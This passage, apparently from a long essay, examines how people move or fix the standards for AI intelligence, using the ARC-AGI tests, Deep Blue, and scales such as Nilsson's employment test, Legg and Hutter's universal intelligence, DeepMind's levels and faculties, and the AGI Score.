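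If a machine's failure at chess is evidence against its intelligence, a machine's success is some evidence for it. Someone who later dismisses the success because search turns out to be enough must also give up the earlier argument from failure. Dreyfus, for example, may have been right in 1997 that Deep Blue's victory had no significance, but in that case the poor computer chess of the 1960s, which he had used as an argument against digital computers, had none either.

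The rule also applies to AI's defenders. If they would have taken a high score on a test as a sign of general intelligence, they can't dismiss a low score as a quirk of the test.

It does not require a critic to give equal weight to success and failure. Take a very easy task, such as counting the mugs on a table. Suppose a general system passes with probability 0.99 and a narrow one with probability 0.9. Starting from 0.2, a pass raises the probability of generality only to about 0.22, while a failure lowers it to about 0.02. A critic can consistently treat failure at counting as serious and success as almost nothing. The critic has to have expected success, though, because the two changes must balance:

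rise after success × P(success) = fall after failure × P(failure)

A critic who was 90 per cent sure that a machine would fail, and would have lowered the probability of generality by 0.05 when it did, has to raise that probability by 0.05 × 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 0.45 if it succeeds. The more confidently someone predicted failure, the more they have to raise the probability after a success. In the retreat that Chen and colleagues described, sceptics do not make this increase. It is hard to hold critics to it, since few write down their probabilities in advance.

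### Neptune and the epicycles

After any success, a critic can remain as sceptical as before by deciding that a narrow system would have had a 0.9 chance of succeeding too. For chess, there were independent grounds for this revision, because IBM's engineers could describe the search and the machine could do nothing except play chess. In other cases, the critic may be raising the estimate only to protect an existing opinion.

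*Summits and Goalposts*, a 2026 essay published on Substack under the username gus1365199, suggests a check based on a distinction from Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science. The essay's author is probably Joshua August Skorburg, a University of Guelph philosopher who, according to Skorburg's university page, goes by Gus and writes on Substack about AI and philosophy. When observations contradict a theory, researchers in a progressive research programme change their hypotheses in a way that yields new predictions, while those in a degenerating one change them only to accommodate the observations.

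Astronomers who held that the Earth was the centre of the universe kept adding epicycles, small circles on top of the planets' main circles, to fit the observed motions. According to the essay, these additions explained old data but predicted nothing new. Much later, astronomers found that Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory required. They supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, and calculated where that planet should be. Johann Galle pointed his telescope there and found Neptune. Both groups protected a theory by adding something to it, but the second group's addition led to a new prediction that could be tested.

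After a machine passes an AI test, a critic can fairly revise the standard by saying what was missing, building a test for it, and predicting how current systems will do. The revision is fair even if the prediction turns out to be wrong. A critic who says only "that wasn't real understanding" is making an ad hoc change to the standard.

The essay has a good example of how a machine can expose a hidden standard. In the author's seminar on AI companions, a student with text-only friendships online realized that it would hurt if one of these friends came to a meeting a short drive away and didn't get in touch. The friendships had always included the assumption that the friends would meet if they could, which nobody can assume of an AI. The student could check this newly discovered requirement against friendships between people, where it clearly mattered, whereas a requirement that people impose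 only on machines has no such support.

The check also applies to those who lower the standard. *AGI definitional chaos and diagnostic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the idea of AGI is a degenerating research programme, because its definition keeps shifting to match whatever current systems do. A company that redefines AGI as roughly what its latest model can do has predicted nothing. But the post is wrong to treat general disagreement about the word as a symptom of degeneration, because people who have meant different things by AGI from the start are not revising a shared hypothesis.

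### The three ARC-AGI tests

*Summits and Goalposts* takes Chollet's ARC-AGI tests as its model of a fair revision. Three tests have come out since 2019, each new one when machines were catching up with people on the previous one or had already caught up. Moving the goalposts would follow the same pattern, so the series is a good place to try the check.

ARC-AGI-1 consists of small puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reports that the winner of the 2020 competition solved about 20 per cent of the private puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations. Large language models did worse. GPT-3 scored zero in 2020, and GPT-4o had reached only 5 per cent by 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI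 o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

That December, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent within the test's $10,000 spending limit and 87.5 per cent with about 172 times as much computing. o3 was trained to reason at length before answering. The next two tests followed in March 2025 and March 2026. The latest scores in the table are from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Test | Released | What it added | AI scores around release | Later AI scores |
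|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Finding a rule from a few examples | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 75.7% and 87.5% (December 2024); 98.5% (June 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 24 March 2025 | Symbols with meanings, and several rules that interact or depend on context | Single digits | 89.2% (June 2026); 95.8% (November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 25 March 2026 | Games with no instructions or stated goal | Below 1% | 7.8% and 30.2% (July 2026); nearly 100% (September 2026) |

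ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years, ARC-AGI-2 a little over one, and ARC-AGI-3 less than six months. But GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a way to act.

Chollet's organization, ARC Prize, did several things that a fair revision requires. It had been working on ARC-AGI-2 since 2022, so the second test was not a hasty response to o3. It called o3's result a genuine breakthrough and wrote that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never encountered, an ability it had said earlier language models lacked. It also disclosed that OpenAI had trained o3 on three-quarters of the public practice puzzles. A critic protecting an old opinion might have used this to dismiss the result, but ARC Prize said it did not yet know how much the training had helped.

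In the same article, ARC Prize also estimated that the coming ARC-AGI-2 might cut o3's score to under 30 per cent even with heavy computing, while a smart person could score over 95 per cent without training. The estimate for o3 held up. OpenAI released a different version of o3 the following April, and it scored 3 per cent at its medium setting, as *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* reports. The estimate for people is harder to judge. At least two people had solved each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2, but the average person tested scored 60 per cent, according to ARC Prize (2025).

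ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) said that humans score 100 per cent. Ten people tried each game, and a game could qualify for the test if two of them finished it. The human score therefore means that somebody in a small group succeeded at each game, which is a much higher standard than a typical person's score. A model that scored 70 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 would have beaten the average person tested but still looked well short of human level.

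The low scores at each release are also weaker evidence than they seem. The designers of ARC-AGI-2 studied where existing systems went wrong, wrote puzzles to exploit those weaknesses, and removed the kinds that brute-force search could solve, so those systems were almost certain to score low. *Summits and Goalposts* is therefore too generous when it compares each release to announcing in advance where a planet will be, because Galle could have looked there and found nothing.

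Predictions about later systems are riskier, and ARC Prize's record on them is mixed. When most of the field was betting on size, Chollet's camp held that making language models bigger would never be enough for ARC-AGI-1. In 2026 ARC Prize could still report that models answering without a reasoning phase did poorly on it. But before releasing ARC-AGI-3, it expected machines to need many more moves than people to finish a game. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the expectation was wrong. Because ARC Prize can say which of its predictions failed, it is doing more than adjusting its theory to fit each new result.

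*ARC-AGI-3*'s explanation of the high scores on the first two tests is a harder case. It suggests that developers had, deliberately or not, trained their models on huge numbers of similar puzzles. One piece of evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, given grids of plain numbers, referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning. ARC uses those colours for those numbers, but the prompt had mentioned neither colours nor ARC. The explanation can be tested, although it looks like the kind of excuse Chen and colleagues complained about. A model that has only practised ARC-like puzzles should do badly on unfamiliar ones, so the designers made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 unlike the public ones. Models at first did very badly on them, which fits the explanation. The later scores count against it, unless developers found a way to practise for those games too.

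ARC Prize has kept the same standard behind all three tests. It wrote in 2024 that people will know AGI has arrived when it becomes "simply impossible" to create tasks that are easy for regular humans but hard for AI. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the gap between the two "definitionally a moving target" because the remaining tasks change as machines improve. But nobody can observe that creating such tasks is impossible. After a year of failed attempts, one designer might conclude that AGI had arrived, while another might ask for a second year. The standard would be much easier to trust if it set the number of designers, the time they had and who counts as "regular", because it would then be much easier to show that it had not been met.

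### Whether news about AI changes people's standards

The history of chess and ARC-AGI concerns experts, who publish their reasons. The AI effect is supposed to be a tendency in people generally, but most of the evidence for it is the testimony of AI researchers. The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin tested something close to it in *The AI Effect* (2023). They asked people how essential various attributes were to being human. Those who had first read about advances in AI rated distinctively human attributes as more essential than other participants did.

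The experiment is better evidence than anecdotes because people who read the AI material changed their view of what makes a human without learning anything new about human beings. But the study asked about being human, not about intelligence. Someone can decide that love matters more to being human than arithmetic does and still think that arithmetic takes intelligence. The study also found that some attributes gained importance, while the complaint about moving goalposts is that abilities lose importance once machines have them.

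It also doesn't settle whether people change their standards out of pride or because they have learned something. A follow-up could help separate the two. Researchers could tell everyone that a machine had mastered some skill, then tell half of them that it used brute-force search and the other half that it learned the skill the way it learns everything else. Only the first half should give the skill much less credit if people are reasoning as the probability calculation recommends, but both halves should if they are protecting human pride.

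### Fixing milestones in advance

Writing down a milestone before a machine reaches it leaves less room to change the standard afterwards. Newman proposed that a good milestone should be clear and easy to evaluate, indicate real effects on the economy and society, measure the ability itself rather than a proxy, and have no "degenerate solutions", his term for ways of passing that miss the point.

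His example of a degenerate solution is a book. Anyone who had chosen "the first published book written by a computer" as a milestone would have had to declare it met in 1984, when *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed* was published, credited to a program called Racter. Publishers were interested because a computer had written it, but the program had almost none of the abilities an author needs. A degenerate solution lets a narrow system pass, so ruling such solutions out keeps the likelihood ratio high.

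Newman preferred real jobs as milestones, such as fixing bugs in open-source software (programs whose code anyone may change), taking on freelance work, acting as an executive assistant, or walking into a stranger's house and doing the laundry. Several of these milestones are sliding scales, such as the length of software project an AI can complete alone, so graded credit suits them better than a pass mark.

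He found a serious problem with most of them. Suppose researchers measure the percentage of open requests for software fixes that an AI can handle. As soon as an AI can handle a kind of request, people will use it to clear those requests, leaving the ones it can't do. The score would stay near zero however good AI became. The same happens to jobs, as employers automate some parts and redefine the rest. A colleague, David Glazer, suggested counting the share of completed fixes that an AI had made without help. This avoids the problem, but it measures how much people use AI in general and can't grade a particular system.

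By the end, Newman thought only two of his milestones met every requirement: doing the laundry and acing the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. The Putnam is an odd choice, since it is a written exam with a fixed syllabus, much like the bar exam. Newman had just criticized the bar exam because GPT-4 could pass it without being able to practise law.

One milestone on Newman's list was several new theorems, discoveries or useful designs in a variety of fields. He wrote in 2023 that these would be "strong evidence" that AI had crossed an important threshold, provided they came from general systems and not specialized ones. In 2026, AI systems proved major theorems in several areas of mathematics. Anyone who accepted his milestone in 2023 can argue about whether those areas were varied enough, but can't now say that proving theorems was never relevant.

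Writing a standard down does not help if an interested party decides when a system has met it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that a definition of AGI must let competent, independent evaluators reach a verdict and must resist capture by those who would profit from it. Microsoft and OpenAI faced this problem because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended partly on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. According to Scientific American, their revised October 2025 agreement requires an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The panel can stop OpenAI from being its own judge, but it will still need a definition precise enough to apply, and the phrase "most economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter leaves a lot open to interpretation.

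Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI development, would rather avoid the term AGI. In early 2026, after another round of claims that AGI had already arrived, she proposed a different milestone, a self-sufficient AI population, in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. This is a set of AI systems with enough chips, power stations, factories and robots to keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would have to repair buildings, mine quartz, manufacture chips and eventually invent new technology when supplies ran short.

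She thought such a population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. She was interested in whether AI could take over the world, and machines that killed everyone before they could maintain themselves would soon shut down too. She also liked the milestone because it exposes disagreements. Many people who say that AGI is already here would find her forecast absurd, so they and she evidently mean different things by "AGI".

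Cotra's milestone is much harder to pass by a trick than chess was, because running an entire industrial economy involves too many different problems. Reaching it would be overwhelming evidence that the machines as a group are generally competent, but failing to reach it is almost no evidence that any one of them lacks general intelligence. No single person could run a chip factory, a quartz mine and a power grid alone, and a very capable AI might fall short because nobody had built enough robots. Cotra accepted that the milestone depends on how widely people deploy AI as well as on what it can do, since she expected companies to automate their own production soon after it became possible. She also expected a period when humans still did a few jobs and nobody could be sure whether the machines needed them.

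## The scales that have been proposed and how each one scores

Cotra's self-sufficient AI population is a single milestone, so it can't be used to grade a system that falls short of it. Other researchers have proposed scales that could in principle grade any system, even one as narrow as Deep Blue. One counts paid jobs, another adds up rewards in simulated worlds, a third ranks machines against skilled people, and the newest tests ten mental faculties. Deep Blue is a good system for comparing these scales because people largely agree about what it could do, so differences in its scores come from the scales themselves.

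### Nilsson's employment test

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". AI programs pass if they can do the jobs that people ordinarily do. Until then, they earn partial credit:

score = jobs that machines can do acceptably ÷ jobs on the list

Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reprints the proposal with Nilsson's sample of 22 jobs, including dishwasher, paralegal, geographer, tour guide, roofer's helper, and marriage and family counselor. The sample came from a list of more than 1,500 jobs, according to his lecture slides, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (Nilsson, 2008).

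Deep Blue can't do any of the 22 jobs. If the full list included professional chess player, Deep Blue would score at most 1 in 1,500, or about 0.07 per cent. Even that would be generous, because chess professionals also teach pupils and explain games to an audience. Deep Blue would get no extra credit for beating Kasparov, since the test measures only whether a machine does a job acceptably.

Nilsson wanted the fraction to measure progress toward human-level AI, which makes it a measure of distance. It grades the whole field, because a dishwashing robot and a proofreading program both add to the same total. But a field that has automated half the jobs may have much more than half the work still to do, as Bar-Hillel found when early success in machine translation left the hardest problems unsolved. The fraction measures degree instead when a grader applies it to one system, as with Deep Blue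 above, because it then shows how much useful work that system can do.

Every job title counts once, so whoever compiles the list also chooses the weights. In a town with one geographer and 99 shop assistants, a machine that can do only the geographer's job scores 50 per cent if the grader counts titles and 1 per cent if the grader counts workers. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) group the test with other definitions built around economic value, and point out that such definitions treat other work as less valuable. Nilsson did at least include every kind of paid work, from unskilled labour to management, as he wrote in his history of AI (2010).

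Nilsson expected some of his colleagues to object that the test was far too difficult. He answered that humans do all of those jobs, so human-level AI should too. However, no single person does all of them. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013), a post from a research institute concerned with AI risk, suggests giving machines the vocational exam for each job, though it acknowledges that probably no single person could pass them all. It also quotes Nilsson's later decision to ask whether people could automate a job, not whether they had. He wrote that many of today's jobs will disappear anyway, as the manufacture of buggy whips did.

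The easiest way to game the test is to bundle separate programs, one for every job. A big enough bundle would get full marks, although MIRI calls it a "Kludge AI" and denies that it would have general intelligence. Nilsson argued instead for general-purpose systems that can learn any of thousands of jobs, and *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) adopted that passage as its goal. His formula doesn't require such learning, but an earlier challenge of his did. In 1996 he asked for an office robot that could do any errand people might reasonably expect of it and work for a year without returning to the factory for reprogramming.

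Engineers can also change a job until a machine can do it. MIRI's example is Google's driverless car, which relied on precise maps of almost every road that the company had made in advance. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, notes that a new technology often transforms a whole process instead of doing what people did. A machine may then do the job without the abilities a human worker needs.

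A study by MIT's FutureTech group resembles the employment test but divides jobs into tasks, so a machine can earn credit for part of a job. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) took more than 3,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations and collected over 17,000 evaluations from people who work in those jobs.

### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted a scale that did not depend on human jobs, senses or culture. They condensed many experts' definitions into one: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then defined each part mathematically.

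An agent is whatever chooses actions, and an environment is whatever responds to them. In each round the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent chooses an action. In one of their examples, somebody tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many heads will come up, winning a dollar if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best strategy is to guess one every time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent eventually notices and changes its guess. The agent's universal intelligence is:

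Υ(π) = sum, over every environment μ in E, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its score.
- μ is an environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in μ, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of μ, meaning the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it.

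The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of each environment. There are infinitely many environments, so Legg and Hutter could not weight them equally. They gave more weight to simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. An intelligent person asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 will answer 10, even though a complicated polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next. An agent that assumes the world is simple will do well in the heavily weighted environments.

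Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so an environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million. Suppose the shortest program for chess against a good opponent is 1,000 bits long, the equivalent of 125 typed characters. (This figure is invented and probably too low.) Winning every game would then add at most 2^(−1000) to an agent's score, which is roughly a decimal point followed by 301 zeros and a 9.

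Deep Blue gets this tiny credit for chess and very little for anything else. Legg and Hutter concluded that its universal intelligence was "very low" and ranked it below a simple learning program that records the action it took after each observation and the reward that followed. Nine times out of ten this program repeats the action that has worked best, and otherwise it acts at random. It would be very bad at chess, but it can learn basic patterns in a huge number of environments, including some with very short programs. Gaining an extra tenth of the available reward in a single environment with a 20-bit program would outweigh perfect chess by a factor of about 10^294.

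The measure therefore scores Deep Blue as most people would expect. It is less clear that it would score people as expected. Medicine and office politics presumably take long programs to describe, so they would add almost nothing to anybody's score either. The heavily weighted environments can still be demanding, because an environment with a short description can be hard to do well in. The rules of chess, for example, are much shorter than any account of how to play well. But Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the human brain is quite specialized, and they wondered whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms.

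Nobody can calculate the score exactly. To be sure that a program is the shortest description of an environment, a tester would have to rule out every shorter one. Some of those programs run forever, and no general method can identify them all. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, noted that the measure is "only asymptotically computable", so building a practical test from it is not straightforward. One remedy is to include a program's running time in the measure of complexity, which makes the complexity computable. The C-Test, an earlier test by José Hernández-Orallo, did this for letter sequences. The sequence a, d, g, j, which continues with m, has a complexity of 9, while harder sequences score 12 or 14.

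The weights follow mathematically from program length, but the length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. A reference machine could have chess built in, so that a 3-bit code describes the game. Chess would then have a weight of one-eighth, and Deep Blue would get one of the highest scores of any narrow program. Legg and Hutter proposed allowing only simple reference machines and expected the choice among those to matter little for highly intelligent agents, but they had not found an elegant solution. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their emphasis on decisions in many environments but rejects their appeal to Occam's razor, without which the weights need some other justification.

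Universal intelligence measures an agent's degree of intelligence, not how much work remains before anyone builds AGI. The exact score covers every environment, so it leaves nothing to infer about the agent's performance. A real test would have to use a sample of environments, and its result would only be evidence about the exact score. A developer who knew the sample could game the test by preparing an agent for those environments alone. Legg and Hutter warned that an agent might even learn the order in which the testers were generating environments. They would accept an agent that relied on a gigantic table of stored answers, provided it succeeded in every environment, whereas Chollet gives no credit for stored skill.

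### Levels of AGI

Shane Legg later co-founded DeepMind, now part of Google, and helped write a much more practical scale there. *Levels of AGI*, published in 2023 by Meredith Ringel Morris, Legg and colleagues, grades performance and generality separately, using a grid with one column for narrow systems and one for general ones.

| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
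|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

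Pocket calculators are at Level 0, "No AI", no matter how well they multiply. To get a level in the general column, a system has to perform at that level on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

Deep Blue is three levels above the ChatGPT of 2023, but in a different column. The grid has no rule for comparing levels across columns, so a grader can't use it to decide which system is more intelligent. That is a strength if intelligence has no single scale, but it also leaves open how much a chess champion's skill should count toward general intelligence.

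The percentiles hide large differences at the top. Lev Alburt believed that 100 grandmasters could beat Deep Blue. If he was right, Deep Blue was not superhuman and would share a level with a program that could beat only 99 per cent of skilled players, even though Deep Blue would easily beat that program.

Morris and her colleagues did not specify exactly which tasks a general system must do, or what proportion of them. Whoever makes those choices decides how much each task counts, and a company could raise its system's level by choosing tasks that suit it or by comparing it with less skilled people. According to Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, the scheme also leaves out physical tasks without explaining why. At least eight of Nilsson's 22 sample jobs are mainly manual, such as dishwasher and farm worker, so a system at the top of the general column might be able to do no more than 14 of the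 jobs, or 64 per cent.

The grid measures degree. It was also meant to track progress toward AGI, but it is a poor measure of distance because its levels only give an order. Moving from Level 1 to Level 2 need not take as much work as moving from Level 2 to Level 3.

OpenAI's five levels, which the company showed its employees in July 2024, depend on what a system does and less on how it ranks against people. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, lists them:

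1. Chatbots that can hold a conversation.
2. Reasoners that solve problems at a human level.
3. Agents that can take actions.
4. Systems that can help with invention.
5. Systems that can do the work of an entire organization.

OpenAI chose the levels and graded itself. Its executives reportedly placed the company at Level 1 and close to Level 2. Deep Blue can't hold a conversation, so it doesn't reach Level 1. Goldman points out that the list did not mention AGI. A company with such a list can decide which level counts as AGI after seeing which one its systems have reached.

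### Whether levels assume a gradual path

Numbered levels can mislead by suggesting that developers will climb them one at a time, and that a system at Level 3 is closer to the top than one at Level 2. Goertzel and Wigmore thought that a system with most of the components of general intelligence might still perform badly on every test. A system might also climb several levels and then get stuck. Adams and colleagues, including Goertzel, repeated a warning from the researchers John Laird and Robert Wray that a design meeting some of the requirements for general intelligence may not be extendable to the rest. Deep Blue is an extreme case, since it reached the fourth level of the narrow column with a design that offered no way into the general one.

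Machines may also acquire abilities in an unexpected order. Nilsson favoured a staged approach and cited a list by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who wanted machines to match the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language of a four-year-old, the manual dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. Language models went far beyond a four-year-old's language while robots still handled objects poorly. Someone who had read Brooks's list as a series of steps would have expected dexterity much sooner.

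Mertens and colleagues distinguished "crashing waves", in which AI suddenly becomes good at a small set of tasks, from "rising tides", in which it improves more continuously at many. Their preliminary results showed little evidence of crashing waves, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to use levels to forecast. But the study covers text-based tasks that language models can attempt, so it doesn't show that AI will gain the remaining abilities gradually.

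The objection applies to levels only when they are used to measure distance. A grader can put a system at Level 4 without assuming that it, or any earlier system, was ever at Level 3, just as a school can place a new pupil in the top class without knowing how the pupil reached that standard or what the pupil will learn next.

### Ten faculties and no total

DeepMind's newer framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026), divides human cognition into ten faculties. The last two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the others. The framework has neither levels nor a total score. Legg and Morris were again co-authors, and Ryan Burnell had led the 2023 study that found three factors in language models' scores. The last column of the table assesses Deep Blue on each of the ten faculties.

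| Faculty | What it covers | What Deep Blue had |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in information from the environment | Moves that an operator entered |
| Generation | Producing text, speech, movements or computer actions | Chess moves |
| Attention | Focusing on what matters | Deeper search of some lines of play |
| Learning | Acquiring new knowledge and skills | None during a game |
| Memory | Storing and retrieving information | Stored chess knowledge |
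| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions | Calculation within chess |
| Metacognition | Monitoring and controlling one's own thinking | Little or none |
| Executive functions | Planning, inhibition and flexibility | Planning within chess |
| Problem solving | Finding solutions in particular subjects | Solutions to chess positions |
| Social cognition | Interpreting and responding to other people | None |

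An evaluator would give the system many different tasks for each faculty, using tasks its developers have not seen. An independent party should check both the tasks and the results. The evaluator would also give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults with at least a high school education or its equivalent. The result is a profile showing the percentage of those adults the system outperforms in each faculty.

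Deep Blue would be at or near the bottom for all ten faculties. It could not read the instructions, and even if somebody translated the tasks for it, it could attempt only the few about chess. If one problem-solving task in 50 was a chess position, Deep Blue would get 2 per cent of the marks for that faculty, and nearly every adult in the sample would do better.

Burnell and colleagues illustrated their method with three hypothetical profiles. The first system falls below the human median on some of the ten faculties, the second beats the median on all ten, and the third outperforms everyone in the sample on all ten. They expected the first system to struggle with at least some real-world tasks and the second to do well at many.

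Few people score above the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would (0.5 to the tenth power). Human abilities are correlated, but even if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a normal distribution, the share would be only about 9 per cent. A system could therefore be below the median on one or two faculties and still be as general as a typical adult. According to the paper, a significant weakness in any faculty would probably stop a system from doing things most people can do. This is more plausible for very low scores than for scores slightly below the median.

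The framework gives no total score, so it doesn't have to weigh memory against social cognition, as the percentage AGI score that other researchers proposed in 2025 does. But it still weights tasks within each faculty. Perception, for example, covers both visual and auditory tasks, and whoever writes the tasks decides how many of each to include. The simplest way to score a faculty is to combine the scores from all its tasks. Burnell and colleagues suggested that a statistical model of the system's ability might be more informative, but the evaluator would still have to choose the tasks. DeepMind builds some of the systems the framework would grade, so it is right to insist on independent checks.

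Developers could game the profile by training on leaked tasks, so the tasks should be held out. The harness can also change what a task measures. If it lets the system search the internet, a test of memory for historical events becomes a test of searching. Burnell and colleagues still wanted to evaluate the whole system, including its tools, because that is what people will use. They acknowledged that this is like concluding that a calculator makes a person more intelligent. Giving the human participants the same tools makes the comparison fairer, but the task still doesn't test memory.

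Tests that compare machines with people have another weakness. Davis observes that designers of human tests assume test takers share the basic features of human intelligence. A program that solves only IQ-test analogies breaks that assumption. The framework's varied, unseen tasks partly address this weakness, because it is much harder to write special programs for questions nobody has seen.

Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues, in *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, complained that most evaluations measure performance at one moment, although a general system must keep adapting. They wanted tests of how fast a system learns, how much it retains, and whether old knowledge helps with new tasks. The DeepMind framework lists learning as one of ten faculties. Someone who agrees with Chollet that intelligence is efficient learning would base most or all of the grade on it.

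The profile measures the degree of ability in each faculty separately. Despite the paper's title, it doesn't measure the distance remaining, because a system at the 40th percentile for social cognition could be a month or a decade from reaching the 50th.

### Deep Blue on the four scales

| Scale | Deep Blue's score | What the scale measures | Who chooses the weights | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
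| Employment test | 0 to 0.07% | Distance for the field, degree for one system | Whoever lists the jobs | Build a separate program for each job |
| Universal intelligence | Very low, below a simple learning program | Degree | Whoever picks the reference machine | Prepare for the sampled environments |
| Levels of AGI | Level 4, narrow column | Degree | Whoever picks the tasks and the comparison group | Pick favourable tasks |
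| Cognitive framework | Near the bottom on all ten faculties | Degree, for each faculty | Whoever writes the tasks | Train on leaked tasks or use outside tools |

Deep Blue's high score comes from the only scale with a separate category for narrow skill. On the other three, it would score below the 2 points out of 100 that a generous grader might give a chess champion.

The scales can also disagree about which of two systems is better. If the simple learning program that Legg and Hutter described played some easy game about as well as a beginner, it would have more universal intelligence than Deep Blue, a lower level in the narrow column, and the same score of zero on Nilsson's 22 jobs. Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that such conflicts are unavoidable because researchers who define intelligence differently are building different things,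 so no common milestone or benchmark can rank them all. Wang cared about how a system's performance changes with experience, not how good it is at one moment. Deep Blue scores nothing by that standard, since it did not improve by playing.

None of the four scales directly measures the strength of evidence for general intelligence, which also depends on how easily a narrow system could get the same score. A score above the median on all ten faculties would be strong evidence if the tasks were new and varied, but much weaker evidence if the developers had seen them.

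## Whether strengths can make up for weaknesses

Burnell and colleagues give a system ten scores without combining them. Five months earlier, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) had added ten scores into a single percentage, on which 100 per cent means AGI. A total like this lets a high score in one ability make up for a low score in another. The extent to which scores can do this is called compensability, and the question is whether a total should allow it.

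### The AGI Score

Hendrycks and colleagues count a system as AGI if it matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They based their list of abilities on Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, psychologists' classification of human mental abilities, derived from more than a century of test results. The list has ten domains worth 10 points each, and the AGI Score is the total. Physical skills don't count. The definition describes tasks rather than a fixed exam. Anyone can check whether a system can do them, so two graders may arrive at somewhat different scores.

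| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around the available flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a few nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
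| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses of a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out text against the clock | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 (2025) scored 30 points higher than GPT-4 (2023). A third of that gain came from sight and hearing, for which GPT-4 had scored zero. Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage because neither could keep learning from experience after training.

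Hendrycks and colleagues have published two totals for GPT-5, and the difference comes from working memory. The paper's summary table gives the model 5 points for working memory and 58 per cent overall. The detailed table gives it 2 points for text, 0 for sound, 1 for images and 1 for combining them. These add up to 4 points, which brings the total to 57 per cent, the figure given on the project's website.

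Equal weights have odd consequences. The speed domain consists of ten tasks worth a point each, so moving a mouse pointer quickly counts as much as planning or working out an unstated rule from feedback. One weakness can also lower scores in several domains. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, report that top models score 15 to 40 points higher on a visual IQ test when the puzzles are described in text. Some of the points GPT-5 lost for reasoning may therefore be a second penalty for poor vision. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable.

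The figures also describe old models. In August 2026 the project's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and nobody appears to have published an AGI Score for a model released in 2026. Researchers still use the framework, though. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) condenses the framework's ten domains into two to model how AI might change human reasoning.

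### What an average can hide

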